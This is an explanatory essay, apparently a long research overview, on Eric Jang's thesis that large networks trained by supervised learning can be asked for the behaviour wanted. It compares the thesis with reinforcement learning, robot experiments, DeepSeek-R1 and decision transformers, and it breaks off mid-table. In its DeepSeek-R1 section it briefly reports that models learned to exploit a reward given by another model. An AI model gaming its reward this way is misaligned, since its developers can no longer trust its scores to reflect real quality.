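# Eric Jang's "Just Ask for Generalization" thesis

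## What does the essay claim, and how does it differ from Sutton's bitter lesson?

*Just Ask for Generalization* (2021) is an essay on machine learning by Eric Jang, who was then a research scientist on Google's robotics team. Jang claims that engineers can train a large neural network to reproduce many kinds of behaviour, both good and bad, and then ask it for the behaviour they want. He thinks this may be easier than optimising for that behaviour directly. He describes this as an engineering principle that guided his own work, and the essay contains no new experiments. Two months later, in *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization* (2021), Jang summarised his reasoning. He argued that a system has to cope with unfamiliar situations anyway once people use it, so researchers might as well prioritise that ability and get the rest by asking.

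Much of the inspiration came from outside robotics. Researchers had recently published scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls predictably with more data, parameters and computing power. OpenAI's DALL-E, announced in January 2021, generated pictures from written descriptions. Users of such systems were also finding that the wording of the prompt changed the quality of the output. Jang points to a tweet about another image generator, which produced far better pictures when the user added the words "Unreal Engine", the name of video-game graphics software. A plausible explanation is that the generator had learned from pictures of every quality and the phrase picked out the polished ones. Jang wanted to do the same with robots. The Gradient Podcast's *Eric Jang on Robots Learning at Google and Generalization via Language* (2022) says his research at the time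 asked whether big data and small algorithms could do for robotics what they had done for computer vision.

### The terms, through a household robot

Jang's thought experiment is a general-purpose robot that must do millions of tasks in untidy, unpredictable surroundings. This section uses a smaller version, a household robot that puts away dishes, folds towels and wipes tables. The state is what its cameras and joint sensors register at a given moment, and the action is what it does next with its motors. A policy, written p(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state; here it is a neural network. Each attempt at emptying the dishwasher produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The return is the total reward over a trajectory. If the designers give one point of reward for every plate that reaches the cupboard unbroken, an attempt that puts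 away seven unbroken plates has a return of seven.

In supervised learning, the designers give the network the right answer for each example and adjust the network until it reproduces those answers. For a robot, the answers can come from a person who steers it by remote control while a computer records every state and action. Training a policy on such recordings is called behaviour cloning. In reinforcement learning (RL), the robot tries actions without being given the right answers, and the training algorithm changes the network to raise the expected return, averaged over all the kitchens and tasks the robot may encounter.

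Generalization means performing well on cases not in the training data, such as a kitchen the robot has never entered. Designers can try to improve it by adding an inductive bias, an assumption that favours some solutions over others. For example, they might hard-code that cupboard doors turn on hinges. Conditioning means giving the network an extra input g that selects its behaviour, so that p(a | s) becomes p(a | s, g). This input can be a goal, a score, or a sentence such as "put away the glasses, slowly".

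### The argument and its evidence

Jang starts from the claim that large amounts of varied data matter more to generalization than clever biases in the model. From this he infers that how much a model generalizes is "directly proportional" to how fast one can push varied data into a sufficiently large network. He argues that supervised learning does this fastest, because networks trained this way are "data sponges" that take in tens of thousands of examples at a time, whereas RL needs a great many attempts to identify which change to the network would help. Engineers should therefore record many policies instead of searching for the single best one, attach to each recording a description of how it went, train one network to imitate them all, and then give the network a description of the behaviour they want.

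In the kitchen example, this means keeping the recordings of the novice who drops plates as well as those of the expert. A network that clones both without labels will behave like a mixture of the two. If each recording is labeled with its score, the network can learn what separates a bad attempt from a good one, and its owner can ask for a good one. The owner can also ask for ten plates when no recording shows more than eight. This is the most ambitious part of the thesis, and Jang acknowledges that he is relying on what he calls the "magic of deep learning generalization".

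For the last step, asking for the wanted behaviour, Jang points to earlier systems that learned from labelled attempts. His evidence for the opening steps is more general, and much of it concerns whether memorising the training data does any harm. Statisticians traditionally expected that it would, because a model that fits every example perfectly has also fitted the noise and should do badly on new cases. Jang shows a graph of double descent, in which error on new cases falls as the model grows, rises as it becomes just large enough to fit all its training data, and then falls again as it grows further. He also cites experiments on grokking, in which networks trained on small synthetic datasets could memorise their examples and then, after much more training, suddenly begin to answer new cases correctly. With more training data, this took less training.

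These results make it reasonable to train a large network until it has absorbed all its training data. They give much less support to the opening statement about varied data, because neither graph compares varied data with a well-chosen inductive bias, and the grokking datasets were small and artificial. DALL-E is more relevant evidence. It could draw a banana performing stand-up comedy, and Jang thinks its training data held no such picture, though the data surely included bananas and comedians separately. Recombining familiar things on request is a different kind of generalization from doing a job better than anyone in the recordings did it.

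Jang gives no evidence for strict proportionality, and it is hard to see what measurement would supply it, since he offers no unit for either variety or generalization. The scaling laws he invokes are power laws rather than proportional relationships, and each halving of a model's error multiplies the data required by the same large factor. Speed of absorption can also matter only within a fixed budget of time or computing power. It seems fairer to read the sentence as a rule of thumb that, of two training methods, the one that gets through more varied data per unit of computation will probably generalize better. The rest of the argument needs this weaker claim but not strict proportionality.

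Igor Mordatch, who reviewed a draft, asked why nobody had already done something so simple. Jang guessed that some people probably were doing it, but that the research community rewards intellectual complexity and the message that "we need better algorithms". He also thought researchers often do not take generalization for granted, so they think first of adding an explicit inductive bias. This explanation is Jang's opinion of his colleagues. The essay lists several earlier papers on training policies with labelled outcomes, and Jang mostly broadened the scope. He proposed treating a wide range of problems this way, wherever someone can easily assemble related problems together with their solutions.

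The essay's most speculative proposal is its closing "recipe for consciousness". Jang proposes training a network to imitate many agents from written descriptions of them, letting it interact with an unfamiliar agent, and then telling it to behave as if it were that agent. A copy of the network would then have to act as the original pretending to be the copy, which would require the copy to model how others see it. Jang aims for a "convincing imitation of consciousness" and says he has not worked out important details.

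### The bitter lesson

Jang's preference for data over cleverness resembles a better-known argument by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to the falling price of computing. During a research project of ordinary length, the available computation is roughly fixed, so researchers gain by adding human knowledge of the problem. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those built on expertise.

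Sutton's examples come from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched enormous numbers of possible continuations, and its success dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with programs that also learned by self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks with only a few built-in assumptions displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the methods that seem to scale without limit. He also argues that researchers should build in only the means of discovering things, not what people have already discovered, because the contents of minds are endlessly complex.

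Both writers distrust built-in human knowledge, and both suspect that researchers cling to it partly because it is satisfying. Sutton treats computation as the scarce resource and names two ways to use it, search and learning. Jang narrows the choice to supervised learning. Within days, the machine-learning researcher Alexander Terenin noticed this difference and asked whether Jang really thought learning could replace search completely.

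In his answer, Jang conceded that a bit of light search can help immensely. He wrote that the contributions of search and learning are hard to separate in AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, because the search is manageable only with a learned network judging the positions, and the network may learn well only because the search supplies good moves. He advised using more learning when search becomes too hard, as he thinks it does in most RL tasks. He added that supervised training is itself a search, one with "a lot more gradient signal per flop of computation". The gradient is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to reduce its error, and a flop is a single arithmetic operation. Supervised training gets more signal because a labelled example gives the correct output, whereas a robot that drops a plate receives only a signal that the attempt went badly.

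That last remark depends on a shift in the meaning of "search". A chess program searches among moves and can find one that no person has played. Supervised training searches among parameter settings for those that best reproduce the answers in the data. That search may be very efficient, but anything better than the data has to come from generalization afterwards. Jang would presumably accept this, since it is his thesis, but it means that his reply leaves Sutton's second method without a full substitute.

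### Experience or imitation

By 2025 Sutton had drawn a conclusion from his own lesson that conflicts with much of what had inspired Jang. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but is unlikely to surpass them in important fields, because good human data are running out and by definition don't contain new discoveries. It proposes that agents learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Its leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker.

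Silver and Sutton do not mention the bitter lesson. Sutton made the connection that September, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for *Richard Sutton*. He said that large language models clearly use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He saw them as in some ways a classic case of the bitter lesson, because adding more human knowledge improves them and feels good, yet he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. That would make them another example of an approach that relies on human knowledge and loses.

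Jang's proposal partly escapes this criticism because his recordings can come from a robot's own attempts, including failures, rather than from people. But another of Sutton's remarks in the interview, "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well," applies to it directly. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks, finds a solution to the problems the network has seen. Sutton argued that when many solutions exist, nothing in the procedure favours one that carries over to new cases, and that when a network does generalize, it is because researchers adjusted things until it did. Double descent and grokking count against such an absolute claim. A very large network can fit its training data in countless ways, most of which don't work on new cases, yet ordinary training often finds one that does. Sutton could still reply that people chose the architectures and settings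 in which this happens.

In the interview, Patel defended language models by arguing that imitation gives a model reasonable first attempts, so it gets some answers right and trial-and-error training has successes to build on. Sutton granted that one could start from human knowledge in principle, but said this had always turned out badly in practice because people get locked into it. A week later, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) maintained that imitation and RL are continuous and complement each other. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, observed in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that researchers at the leading laboratories treat Sutton's essay almost as scripture and assume that language models satisfy it, because more computation reliably improves them. He also disputed Sutton's comparison with animals, arguing that a newborn zebra runs within minutes and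 so cannot be starting from nothing. He called training on internet text "our crappy evolution" (quoted by DEV Community).

Both advocates of experience have since founded companies. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported in January, and *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Sutton had left to start Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a conversation recorded after Oak Lab's founding, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson and said there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge. His co-founder Javed went further, saying that any amount of training beforehand is fine and that the real disagreement is over the model no longer learning once people start to use it.

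In 2021 Jang argued that improving from experience is a behaviour, which engineers should not confuse with the algorithm that produces it. Supervised training, he wrote, might teach a network to look at its own failed attempt and do better on the next. Silver and Sutton define an RL algorithm broadly enough to include such a network, since they count adaptation "in-context", from feedback the network receives while its parameters stay fixed. But Sutton wanted more than that in the Sequoia conversation, where he complained that today's assistants remember things about their users but "their weights never change".

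## Does supervised learning absorb varied data better than reinforcement learning?

Jang replied to Terenin that supervised training gets more signal from each arithmetic operation. His reply summarizes a longer argument in *Just Ask for Generalization* about how many attempts each network update requires.

### The cost of one update

RL tries to raise the expected return, E[r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T)], where r is the reward at each step and E is an average over starting situations and everything that can follow from them. If an expert could name the right action in every state, behaviour cloning would be enough. Without one, the algorithm has to work out from the returns alone how to change the network's parameters, θ. It can't differentiate the return directly, because no formula connects θ to physical outcomes such as a plate hitting the floor.

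The log-derivative trick gets round this. For a given starting situation, let p(x) be the probability that the robot's policy leads to the sequence of events x, and R(x) the return that follows. The expected return is the sum of p(x) · R(x) over all possible sequences, and only p depends on θ. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

∇E[R(x)] = E[R(x) · ∇log p(x)].

The right-hand side is an average that a robot can estimate by acting. After each attempt, the algorithm makes the actions just taken more likely, in proportion to the return. Some of those actions preceded a good result by chance, and the effect of chance averages out only over many attempts.

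Reinforcement learning has to average its gradient estimate over starting situations, because a change that helps in one kitchen may do harm in another, and over actions, because each attempt samples only one of the many actions the policy might have taken. Jang concludes that matching the gradient from one expert label takes on the order of H(s₀) × H(a) times as many attempts, where s₀ is the starting situation, a is the action and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is.

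Measuring success also takes a lot of data. Suppose a robot succeeds at a task half the time, and its engineers want to measure this rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. The margin of error over n attempts is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), so they need about 2,400 attempts. Measuring a thousand tasks this precisely takes 2.4 million attempts, which would take a single robot about four and a half years at a minute each. Each update to the policy then makes the measurements out of date. Jang cites a real case, OpenAI's team for the video game Dota, which needed millions of examples in each batch to reduce the noise to an acceptable level.

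Jang calls his formula "hand-wavy", and it fails if taken literally. A million equally likely tasks have an entropy of about 20 bits, so the formula multiplies the number of attempts by only about 20. With only one possible starting situation, the entropy is zero, so the formula predicts zero attempts. What matters is the variance of R(x) · ∇log p(x), which depends on how much returns differ, while entropy depends only on probabilities. Two equally likely actions have one bit of entropy whether their returns differ by a hundredth of a point or by a hundred points.

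The thousand-task example also overstates how many attempts RL needs. Improving average performance doesn't require knowing the success rate on every task. About 2,400 attempts, each on a task drawn at random, will measure the average across all tasks to within two percentage points, however many tasks there are. Each attempt also samples a starting situation and a set of actions together, so the number of attempts needed to cover one need not be multiplied by the number needed to cover the other. Supervised learning has to average over situations too, and it isn't expected to sample all of them before each update. The only part of the argument that remains is that sampled actions and delayed rewards add considerable noise to RL.

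The comparison also leaves out the difficulty of obtaining correct answers. Jang acknowledges that engineers often have no expert to supply them. His own recipe uses recordings of mixed quality, which give a precise gradient only towards the recorded actions, which may not be correct.

### Learning from recorded experience

Offline RL seems to offer a solution, since it reuses old recordings and is still meant to find the best policy. Its standard method, Q-learning, trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the return a robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. The training target is the reward just received plus the network's estimate for the best action in the next state. Using the network's own estimate as part of its target is called bootstrapping.

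Jang gave three reasons to expect trouble. Researchers already knew that training can become unstable when it combines bootstrapping, a neural network and data from a different policy (the "deadly triad"). He cited work in which repeated bootstrapping reduced a network's capacity, which would be especially harmful if networks generalize because of their large capacity. And colleagues who had tried several offline methods on large robotics problems found them harder to get working than behaviour cloning.

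Later experiments support Jang's suspicion of bootstrapping but suggest a different cause. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested offline RL methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. The tests supplied exact state information and excluded goals that might require generalizing beyond the data. No standard method solved all four tasks, and performance often levelled off far below the maximum. Making one network 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve the hardest, which involves moving eight cubes.

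Park and colleagues blame the horizon, the number of steps over which a decision has consequences. Each bootstrapped target contains some error, which carries over into the target for the step before it. Looking several steps ahead before using the network's estimate shortens this chain, and they found that it improved both scaling and final performance. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, worked out how the error grows. If errors at different steps are roughly independent and future rewards count as much as immediate ones, the typical error at the start of a task is about √(H × L), where H is the horizon and L is the average squared error on a single step. With a typical one-step error of 0.1, the starting estimate is off by about 1 over a hundred steps and by about 10 over ten thousand.

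Jang's recipe begins with choosing a method that can minimise training loss on massive datasets, but a Q-learning network can have a very low training loss and still badly misestimate the value of the situation it starts in. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) found that adding more separate transitions to each batch did not reliably improve results on two simulated tasks, while a modified method kept improving as it trained on longer stretches of each trajectory.

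However, behaviour cloning also failed in the billion-step experiments, solving none of the eight-cube task even though it has no bootstrapped targets. Absorbing data quickly was therefore not enough, even with more data than almost any robotics laboratory has. Park's explanation is that the mapping from states to good actions also becomes harder to learn as tasks get longer. A hybrid of behaviour cloning and value learning over a shortened horizon performed best overall.

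Park's blog post *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025) distinguishes scaling in width, where one model handles more tasks, from scaling in depth, where it handles longer and harder ones. Earlier studies had already scaled offline RL in width, but Park thinks Q-learning cannot yet scale in depth beyond roughly a hundred meaningful decisions. Jang's claim concerns varied data, so it is mostly about width, and the failures in depth don't show that value learning absorbs variety badly. Park also excludes on-policy RL from the criticism. It has scaled well in board games and language models, where new attempts can be generated quickly, but a robot would need months to produce as many.

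Value learning is improving quickly. Xu and colleagues extend a training target through a recorded action only if the network rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives proposed by a behaviour-cloned model. This avoids learning from the recorded robot's mistakes, and on long simulated tasks it beat earlier methods for shortening the horizon. Because the method uses supervised learning to propose the alternatives, the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning looks less stark than it did in 2021.

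Supervised learning has problems that more data does not fix. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built simulated tasks with computer-generated demonstrations that resemble human ones. Cloned policies kept improving long after their error on held-out data had begun to rise, which fits Jang's view that memorisation can be harmless or even useful. But on one task, policies trained on 50,000 episodes did slightly worse than policies trained on 10,000 from the same source, and using a model four times larger did not remove the effect. Policies that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely, even with an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time worked. Park and Levine have not settled why, but the result counts against Jang's advice to train the network in the simplest way possible.

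### What happened with real robots

Jang had tested his approach on real robots before he wrote the essay. In *BC-Z* (2022), Jang, Irpan and colleagues trained one network to control a robot arm from camera images and a command. Seven operators used virtual-reality controllers to record 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks on 12 robots, about 125 hours of robot time. An existing language model converted each written command into 512 numbers, which the network received along with the images. The team then told the robot to do tasks it had no demonstrations of, such as putting grapes in a ceramic bowl. Most of these tasks combined objects that had never appeared together in training.

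The abstract reports 44% success, but only for the 24 new tasks on which the robot succeeded at least once. Across all 28 tasks in the results, it succeeded 38% of the time with one distracting object on the table and 32% with four or five. When the command was a video of a person doing the task, success fell to 4%. Many failures came in the last centimetre, when the robot had gone to the right object but failed to close its gripper or failed to let go.

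The case for varied data comes from comparing a general network, trained on the full dataset, with networks trained on a single task. At placing a bottle in a ceramic bowl, a single-task network trained on a thousand demonstrations succeeded 5% of the time, and the general network succeeded 52% of the time. At placing a sponge in a tray, a single-task network trained on more than 300 demonstrations never succeeded. The general network was trained on no demonstrations of that task, yet it succeeded 82% of the time, even with several distracting objects present. The general network also had much more data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of variety. The gaps are still hard to explain unless training on other tasks helped.

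*BC-Z* doesn't compare supervised learning with RL, and its data were collected less passively than "sponge" suggests. More than half of the demonstrations came from sessions in which the robot attempted a task and a person took over when it was about to fail. The team repeated this over 16 rounds, each with the latest policy. With the total amount of data held fixed, replacing half of the ordinary demonstrations with these corrected attempts raised success on the bottle task from 27% to 53%. The robot benefited from data about its own mistakes. On-policy RL also provides such data, but here a person showed the robot what to do instead.

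Careful design also mattered. The team defined each training action as movement towards a position several moments ahead, because copying the operator's tiny movements at each instant made the robot dither. Without this change, success on the bottle task fell from 45% to 3% in a version that identified tasks by number. Such a large effect from a labelling detail makes it hard to accept without qualification the claim that variety matters more than clever assumptions.

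In *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization*, Jang also used *BC-Z* to support his suggestion that a model trained on enough text acquires a general ability to recombine concepts. Language is full of recombinations, and a person who knows "red apple" and "green grass" can understand "red grass". Jang suggested that engineers could "bolt on" this ability to a robot or a vision system. He proposed keeping a large language model at the centre and adding small networks to translate images into its inputs and its outputs into actions. He noted that his team had struggled for years to make the robot follow videos, and saw progress on new tasks only after forcing the robot's representation of each video to match that of the written command.

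Jang also predicted, with 70% confidence, that within five years (by 17 December 2026) the best model on some vision benchmark that involves no language, such as ImageNet classification, would use internet-scale language data. It could do so either by training on the data or by reusing a language model. It is unclear whether a vision model trained on web images and their captions would count, because it has learned from a great deal of language, but Jang seems to have had text-only datasets in mind.

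Jang left Google in 2022 for Halodi Robotics, a maker of humanoid robots that later became 1X. In *leaving 1x* (2026), written when he left the company, he described *BC-Z* as a bet on the "surprising data-absorption capabilities of supervised learning" and said 1X's next bet was on models that generate video. Such models learn what usually happens when people and objects move, which is much of what a robot needs to know.

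By September he had changed his mind about which data to collect. Jang (2026), in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, wrote that he used to think home robots would need millions of hours of remote-controlled recordings from customers' homes. He now thinks broad data can supply the generalization even when it looks quite unlike the robot's own experience, and that a small amount from the target robot can then supply control. He gives rough quantities for a typical training collection:

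- millions of hours of video filmed from a person's point of view
- hundreds of thousands of hours from hand-held grippers that people use to record manipulation
- tens of thousands of hours of remote-controlled robots of various kinds
- a few hours of high-quality demonstrations on the robot in question

On these figures, the robot's own demonstrations are about a millionth of the human video. This is a stronger version of the original thesis, because the varied data no longer has to come from robots. Jang also reports that general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic now perform some robot tasks quite competently without specialised training, which is close to what he hoped bolted-on language would achieve. But those models were trained with both supervised learning and RL, so their success can't be credited to either alone.

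### Reasoning models

The most serious challenge to Jang's low opinion of RL came from language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to solve hard problems through on-policy RL. DeepSeek started with a base model trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, mostly from web pages and books. It then gave the model questions in mathematics, coding and logic without showing it any worked solutions. Simple rules rewarded the model for correct final answers, code that passed test cases, and reasoning set out in the required format.

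For each question, the model produced 16 answers. The algorithm scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then made answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If four of the 16 are right and each right answer earns one point, a right answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

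During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average for human competitors. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

The training run provided very little information about correctness. It lasted 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so all the correctness verdicts together would fit in less than a megabyte. On a question that the model gets right once in a hundred tries, a verdict carries only 0.08 bits on average. A written solution, by contrast, gives supervised learning a target at every token. In this sense Jang was right that RL absorbs data slowly, but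 he was wrong to expect that this would make it a poor choice. A small amount of information about which answers are correct turned out to be extremely valuable to a model that had already absorbed a great deal.

Jang gave much the same explanation in February 2026, describing it as an outsider's guess. He said the base model had to be strong enough to sometimes produce coherent reasoning, or RL would have had nothing to reinforce. The arithmetic supports him, since a model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 tries, while one that solves it once in a thousand times has less than a 2% chance. He also credited training on the model's latest attempts, rule-based rewards, and enough computing power to generate long answers in bulk. He concluded more generally that an algorithm that fails from a weak starting point may succeed from a strong one.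 His 2021 estimate did not account for the starting point. Supervised pretraining concentrates a model's probability on sensible answers, which lowers the entropy of its actions and, by his formula, makes RL more efficient.

Jang also acknowledged the limits of asking. Phrases such as "let's think step by step" had improved language models' answers in 2022, and engineers spent the following year looking for better ones. Jang now regards this as a search for useful circuits that happened to form in pretraining. He thinks those circuits were too weak in models of that period for any prompt to compensate. This is a large concession, because he had proposed getting the best behaviour out of a network by asking for it.

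Researchers disagree about whether RL creates new abilities or brings out existing ones, and the R1 experiments support both views. *DeepSeek-R1* presents self-checking as something that emerged during RL, but also notes in its appendix that the base model had seen a lot of mathematical and programming text, including some answers written by OpenAI's models, and could already generate plausible solutions for RL to select from. The jump from 15.6% to 77.9% doesn't settle the question, because a model that gets the right answer on about one try in six evidently has some of the ability already. A better test would use problems that the base model fails even after thousands of tries.

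The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is just as hard to interpret. The DeepSeek team suspected that human solutions would hold the model back, since people often leave out the checking and second thoughts that help a model reason. A separate version, fine-tuned on a few thousand worked examples, scored 59.0% on the AIME, well below R1-Zero, but did better than R1-Zero at following instructions and on some coding tests. It also had only thousands of examples to learn from, compared with R1-Zero's millions of attempts, and 59.0% is still a huge improvement on the base model for so little data. Supervised learning was very good at absorbing solutions once RL had discovered them. When the team later trained smaller models to imitate reasoning that the larger one had found, the smaller models outperformed their original versions.

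RL also needs a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. R1-Zero remained weak at writing and open-ended questions, which no simple rule can grade, and the team found that models could learn to exploit a reward that came from another model. Much of the variety in the finished system, R1, therefore came from supervised data, used between two stages of RL. Jang expects the balance between supervised learning and RL to shift again. He suggested in February that future base models might produce good reasoning from the start, because so much machine-written reasoning is now available for training, and that simpler methods in which a model imitates its own successes might then work nearly as well as on-policy RL.

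## Can a model perform well because it is asked for a good result?

R1-Zero found its solutions through millions of attempts at hard problems. Jang had hoped to avoid that kind of search. The recipe in *Just Ask for Generalization* has three steps:

1. Choose a training method that can fit massive datasets. For Jang, this means supervised learning.
2. Instead of learning a single task, learn p(y | x, task), the probability of each solution y to a problem x, over many related tasks. Then ask for the wanted task.
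3. Describe the tasks in a way that separates the recordings from one another but still works for new descriptions. Jang suggests ordinary language.

Choosing a description involves a tradeoff between precision and generality. A unique serial number for each recording would separate them perfectly, but the network couldn't interpret a number it hadn't seen in training. The label "kitchen work" would apply to many new cases but give the network almost no information about what to do. "Stack the bowls without chipping them" is precise, and a network that has never seen the sentence may still know all its words.

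Researchers had already turned control problems into inference problems. They assumed that an attempt succeeds and calculated which actions most probably led to that success. This restates the original problem in different mathematics. Jang wanted to build what he calls a "meta-problem", a large collection of similar problems whose solutions are easy to obtain. For example, it is hard to find the motor commands that put a cup on a particular shelf. But whenever a robot moves a cup, the recording shows which commands put it where it ended up. A network can learn from thousands of these recordings and then infer the commands for the shelf.

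### Asking for a score or a goal

Jang's main example is the decision transformer, which Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and others introduced in 2021. It uses a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, to learn p(action | state, return) from both good and bad attempts, where the return is the reward still to come. If the household robot's owner asks for eight unbroken plates, the requested return starts at eight and falls to five once three plates are in the cupboard.

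Hindsight relabelling does something similar with goals. Suppose the robot tries to put a mug in the sink but leaves it on the drying rack. The recording is a bad example of putting the mug in the sink, but it becomes a correct example if the engineers relabel it "put the mug on the drying rack". The robot's movements may still be clumsy, and the mug may have landed there by accident. Jang particularly liked having people describe recordings in words afterwards, because they can mention the robot's skill or how much it explored as well as the task.

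Jang credits several forerunners of these methods. Hindsight Experience Replay introduced goal relabelling to RL in 2017. In 2019, work on upside-down RL and on reward-conditioned policies trained networks to produce the actions that go with a requested reward. DeepMind found with AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, that imitating players of every level, with their skill as an extra input, worked better than imitating only experts. *RvS* (2021), published two months after Jang's essay, brought requests for goals and rewards into a single framework.

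Jang also wanted to exceed the skill shown in the training data. D-REX adds varying amounts of noise to an imperfect policy and trains a network to rank the resulting attempts, on the assumption that more noise makes the policy worse. The ranking can then extend to attempts better than any in the data. In Watch-Try-Learn, Jang and his colleagues trained a network to predict improved behaviour from a weaker policy's attempt.

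### Forty-one Atari games

Jang helped with an early large test of the idea, *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022), which trained one network to play 41 Atari games. The data came from the training of an older RL agent. For each game, the team used two training runs and took a million steps from each of 50 stages of learning in each run, for a total of 4.1 billion steps. They kept all of this data, which ranged from beginner to expert play.

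Requesting the same return in every game would be awkward, because a good score in one game may be impossible in another. The network therefore learned to predict returns as well as actions. To favor returns that were high but plausible, it picked a target return R at each step with probability proportional to P(R) × exp(κR), where P(R) is its estimate of how likely that return is and κ sets how strongly it prefers high returns. It then chose an action to match that target.

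On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, the network scored 126%, averaged over the middle half of the results. The training data scored 101%. The comparison with behaviour cloning is more informative, because Lee and colleagues used the same data and the same kind of network and left out only the returns. Asking for a good result made a large difference. The decision transformer did better in 31 of the 41 games, and in Asterix it scored 14,706 against 5,163 for behaviour cloning.

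Bad recordings were also useful. Behaviour cloning improved when the team trained it on only the best tenth of the data, but a decision transformer trained on all the data still did better. This supports Jang's advice to keep the recordings of the novice who drops plates.

The results against RL were more mixed. Offline Q-learning did poorly on so many games, and larger networks helped it little, whereas the decision transformer improved steadily from 10 million to 200 million parameters. The type of network doesn't fully explain the gap, because a return-conditioned model also beat Q-learning when both used the same type. But RL agents that specialised in one game remained the strongest overall, and a single agent trained by live trial and error on all the games sometimes beat the decision transformer easily, as in Bank Heist, where it scored 1,070 and the decision transformer scored 5.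 Each multi-game model had only one training run, so small differences between them are unreliable.

In several games, the decision transformer's three best attempts beat the best score in its data, which is some evidence for the most ambitious part of Jang's thesis. However, the network had been trained on recordings of all 41 games. For five new games, the team trained it further on 500,000 steps of each, so the experiment doesn't show that the network could play a game it hadn't been trained on just by being asked.

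Peebles, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints*, applied the same approach to training neural networks. They saved 23 million snapshots from more than a hundred thousand training runs, recording the network's parameters and performance in each. Their model, G.pt, takes a network's current parameters, its current error and the error the user wants, and generates new parameters meant to achieve that error. This closely resembles Jang's proposal to use supervised learning to learn policy improvement itself.

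For small networks that classify images or balance a pole, one update from G.pt did as well as thousands of steps of standard training, though the standard methods overtook it with enough steps. Each combination of dataset, network design and performance measure also needed its own G.pt. The errors and returns it produced closely followed the requests within the range of the training snapshots, but Peebles and colleagues report only a limited ability to go beyond that range.

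### Lucky successes

A robot can get a good result by luck, so a model that imitates good results will also imitate bad decisions that happened to turn out well. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, while a gamble gives 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Every recording with a return of 10 comes from the gamble, so a decision transformer asked for 10 will always gamble. Its average reward will be 0.1 × 10 = 1, a fifth of the safe action's reward. More data won't help, because the model has correctly learned which action goes with 10. The owner could ask for 5 instead, but would have to know already that 5 is the best reliable result.

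The sampling method from the Atari experiment doesn't solve this. If half the recordings contain the gamble, the network will assign probability 0.05 to a return of 10 and probability 0.5 to a return of 5. With κ = 1, the method gives 10 a weight of 0.05 × e¹⁰ ≈ 1,101 and 5 a weight of 0.5 × e⁵ ≈ 74, so it samples 10 as the target return about 94% of the time. The problem didn't show up in the Atari experiment because Atari games are nearly deterministic. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, a request for a high return favours actions with a high best-case return over actions with a high average return.

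Sometimes no request will make a model perform well. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which every attempt either succeeds or fails. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, but the robot in the training data chose the bad one 90% of the time. The two actions then account for equal numbers of successes (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). A model asked for success will therefore choose between them at random and succeed half the time, when it could have succeeded 90% of the time by always choosing the good action.

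*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proved that a model of this kind can reliably deliver a requested outcome only if the outcome carries no information about luck in the environment. The paper's fix, ESPER, groups trajectories by what the agent did. To keep luck out of the grouping, it trains a network to predict what the environment will do next and penalises any grouping that makes the prediction easier. It then labels each trajectory with its group's average return. In the example above, all the gambles would be labelled 1, including the winning ones, and a request for 5 would select the safe action.

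Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a gambling task, Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and the number puzzle 2048. The best possible average score on each is 1.

| Task | Decision transformer | Offline Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
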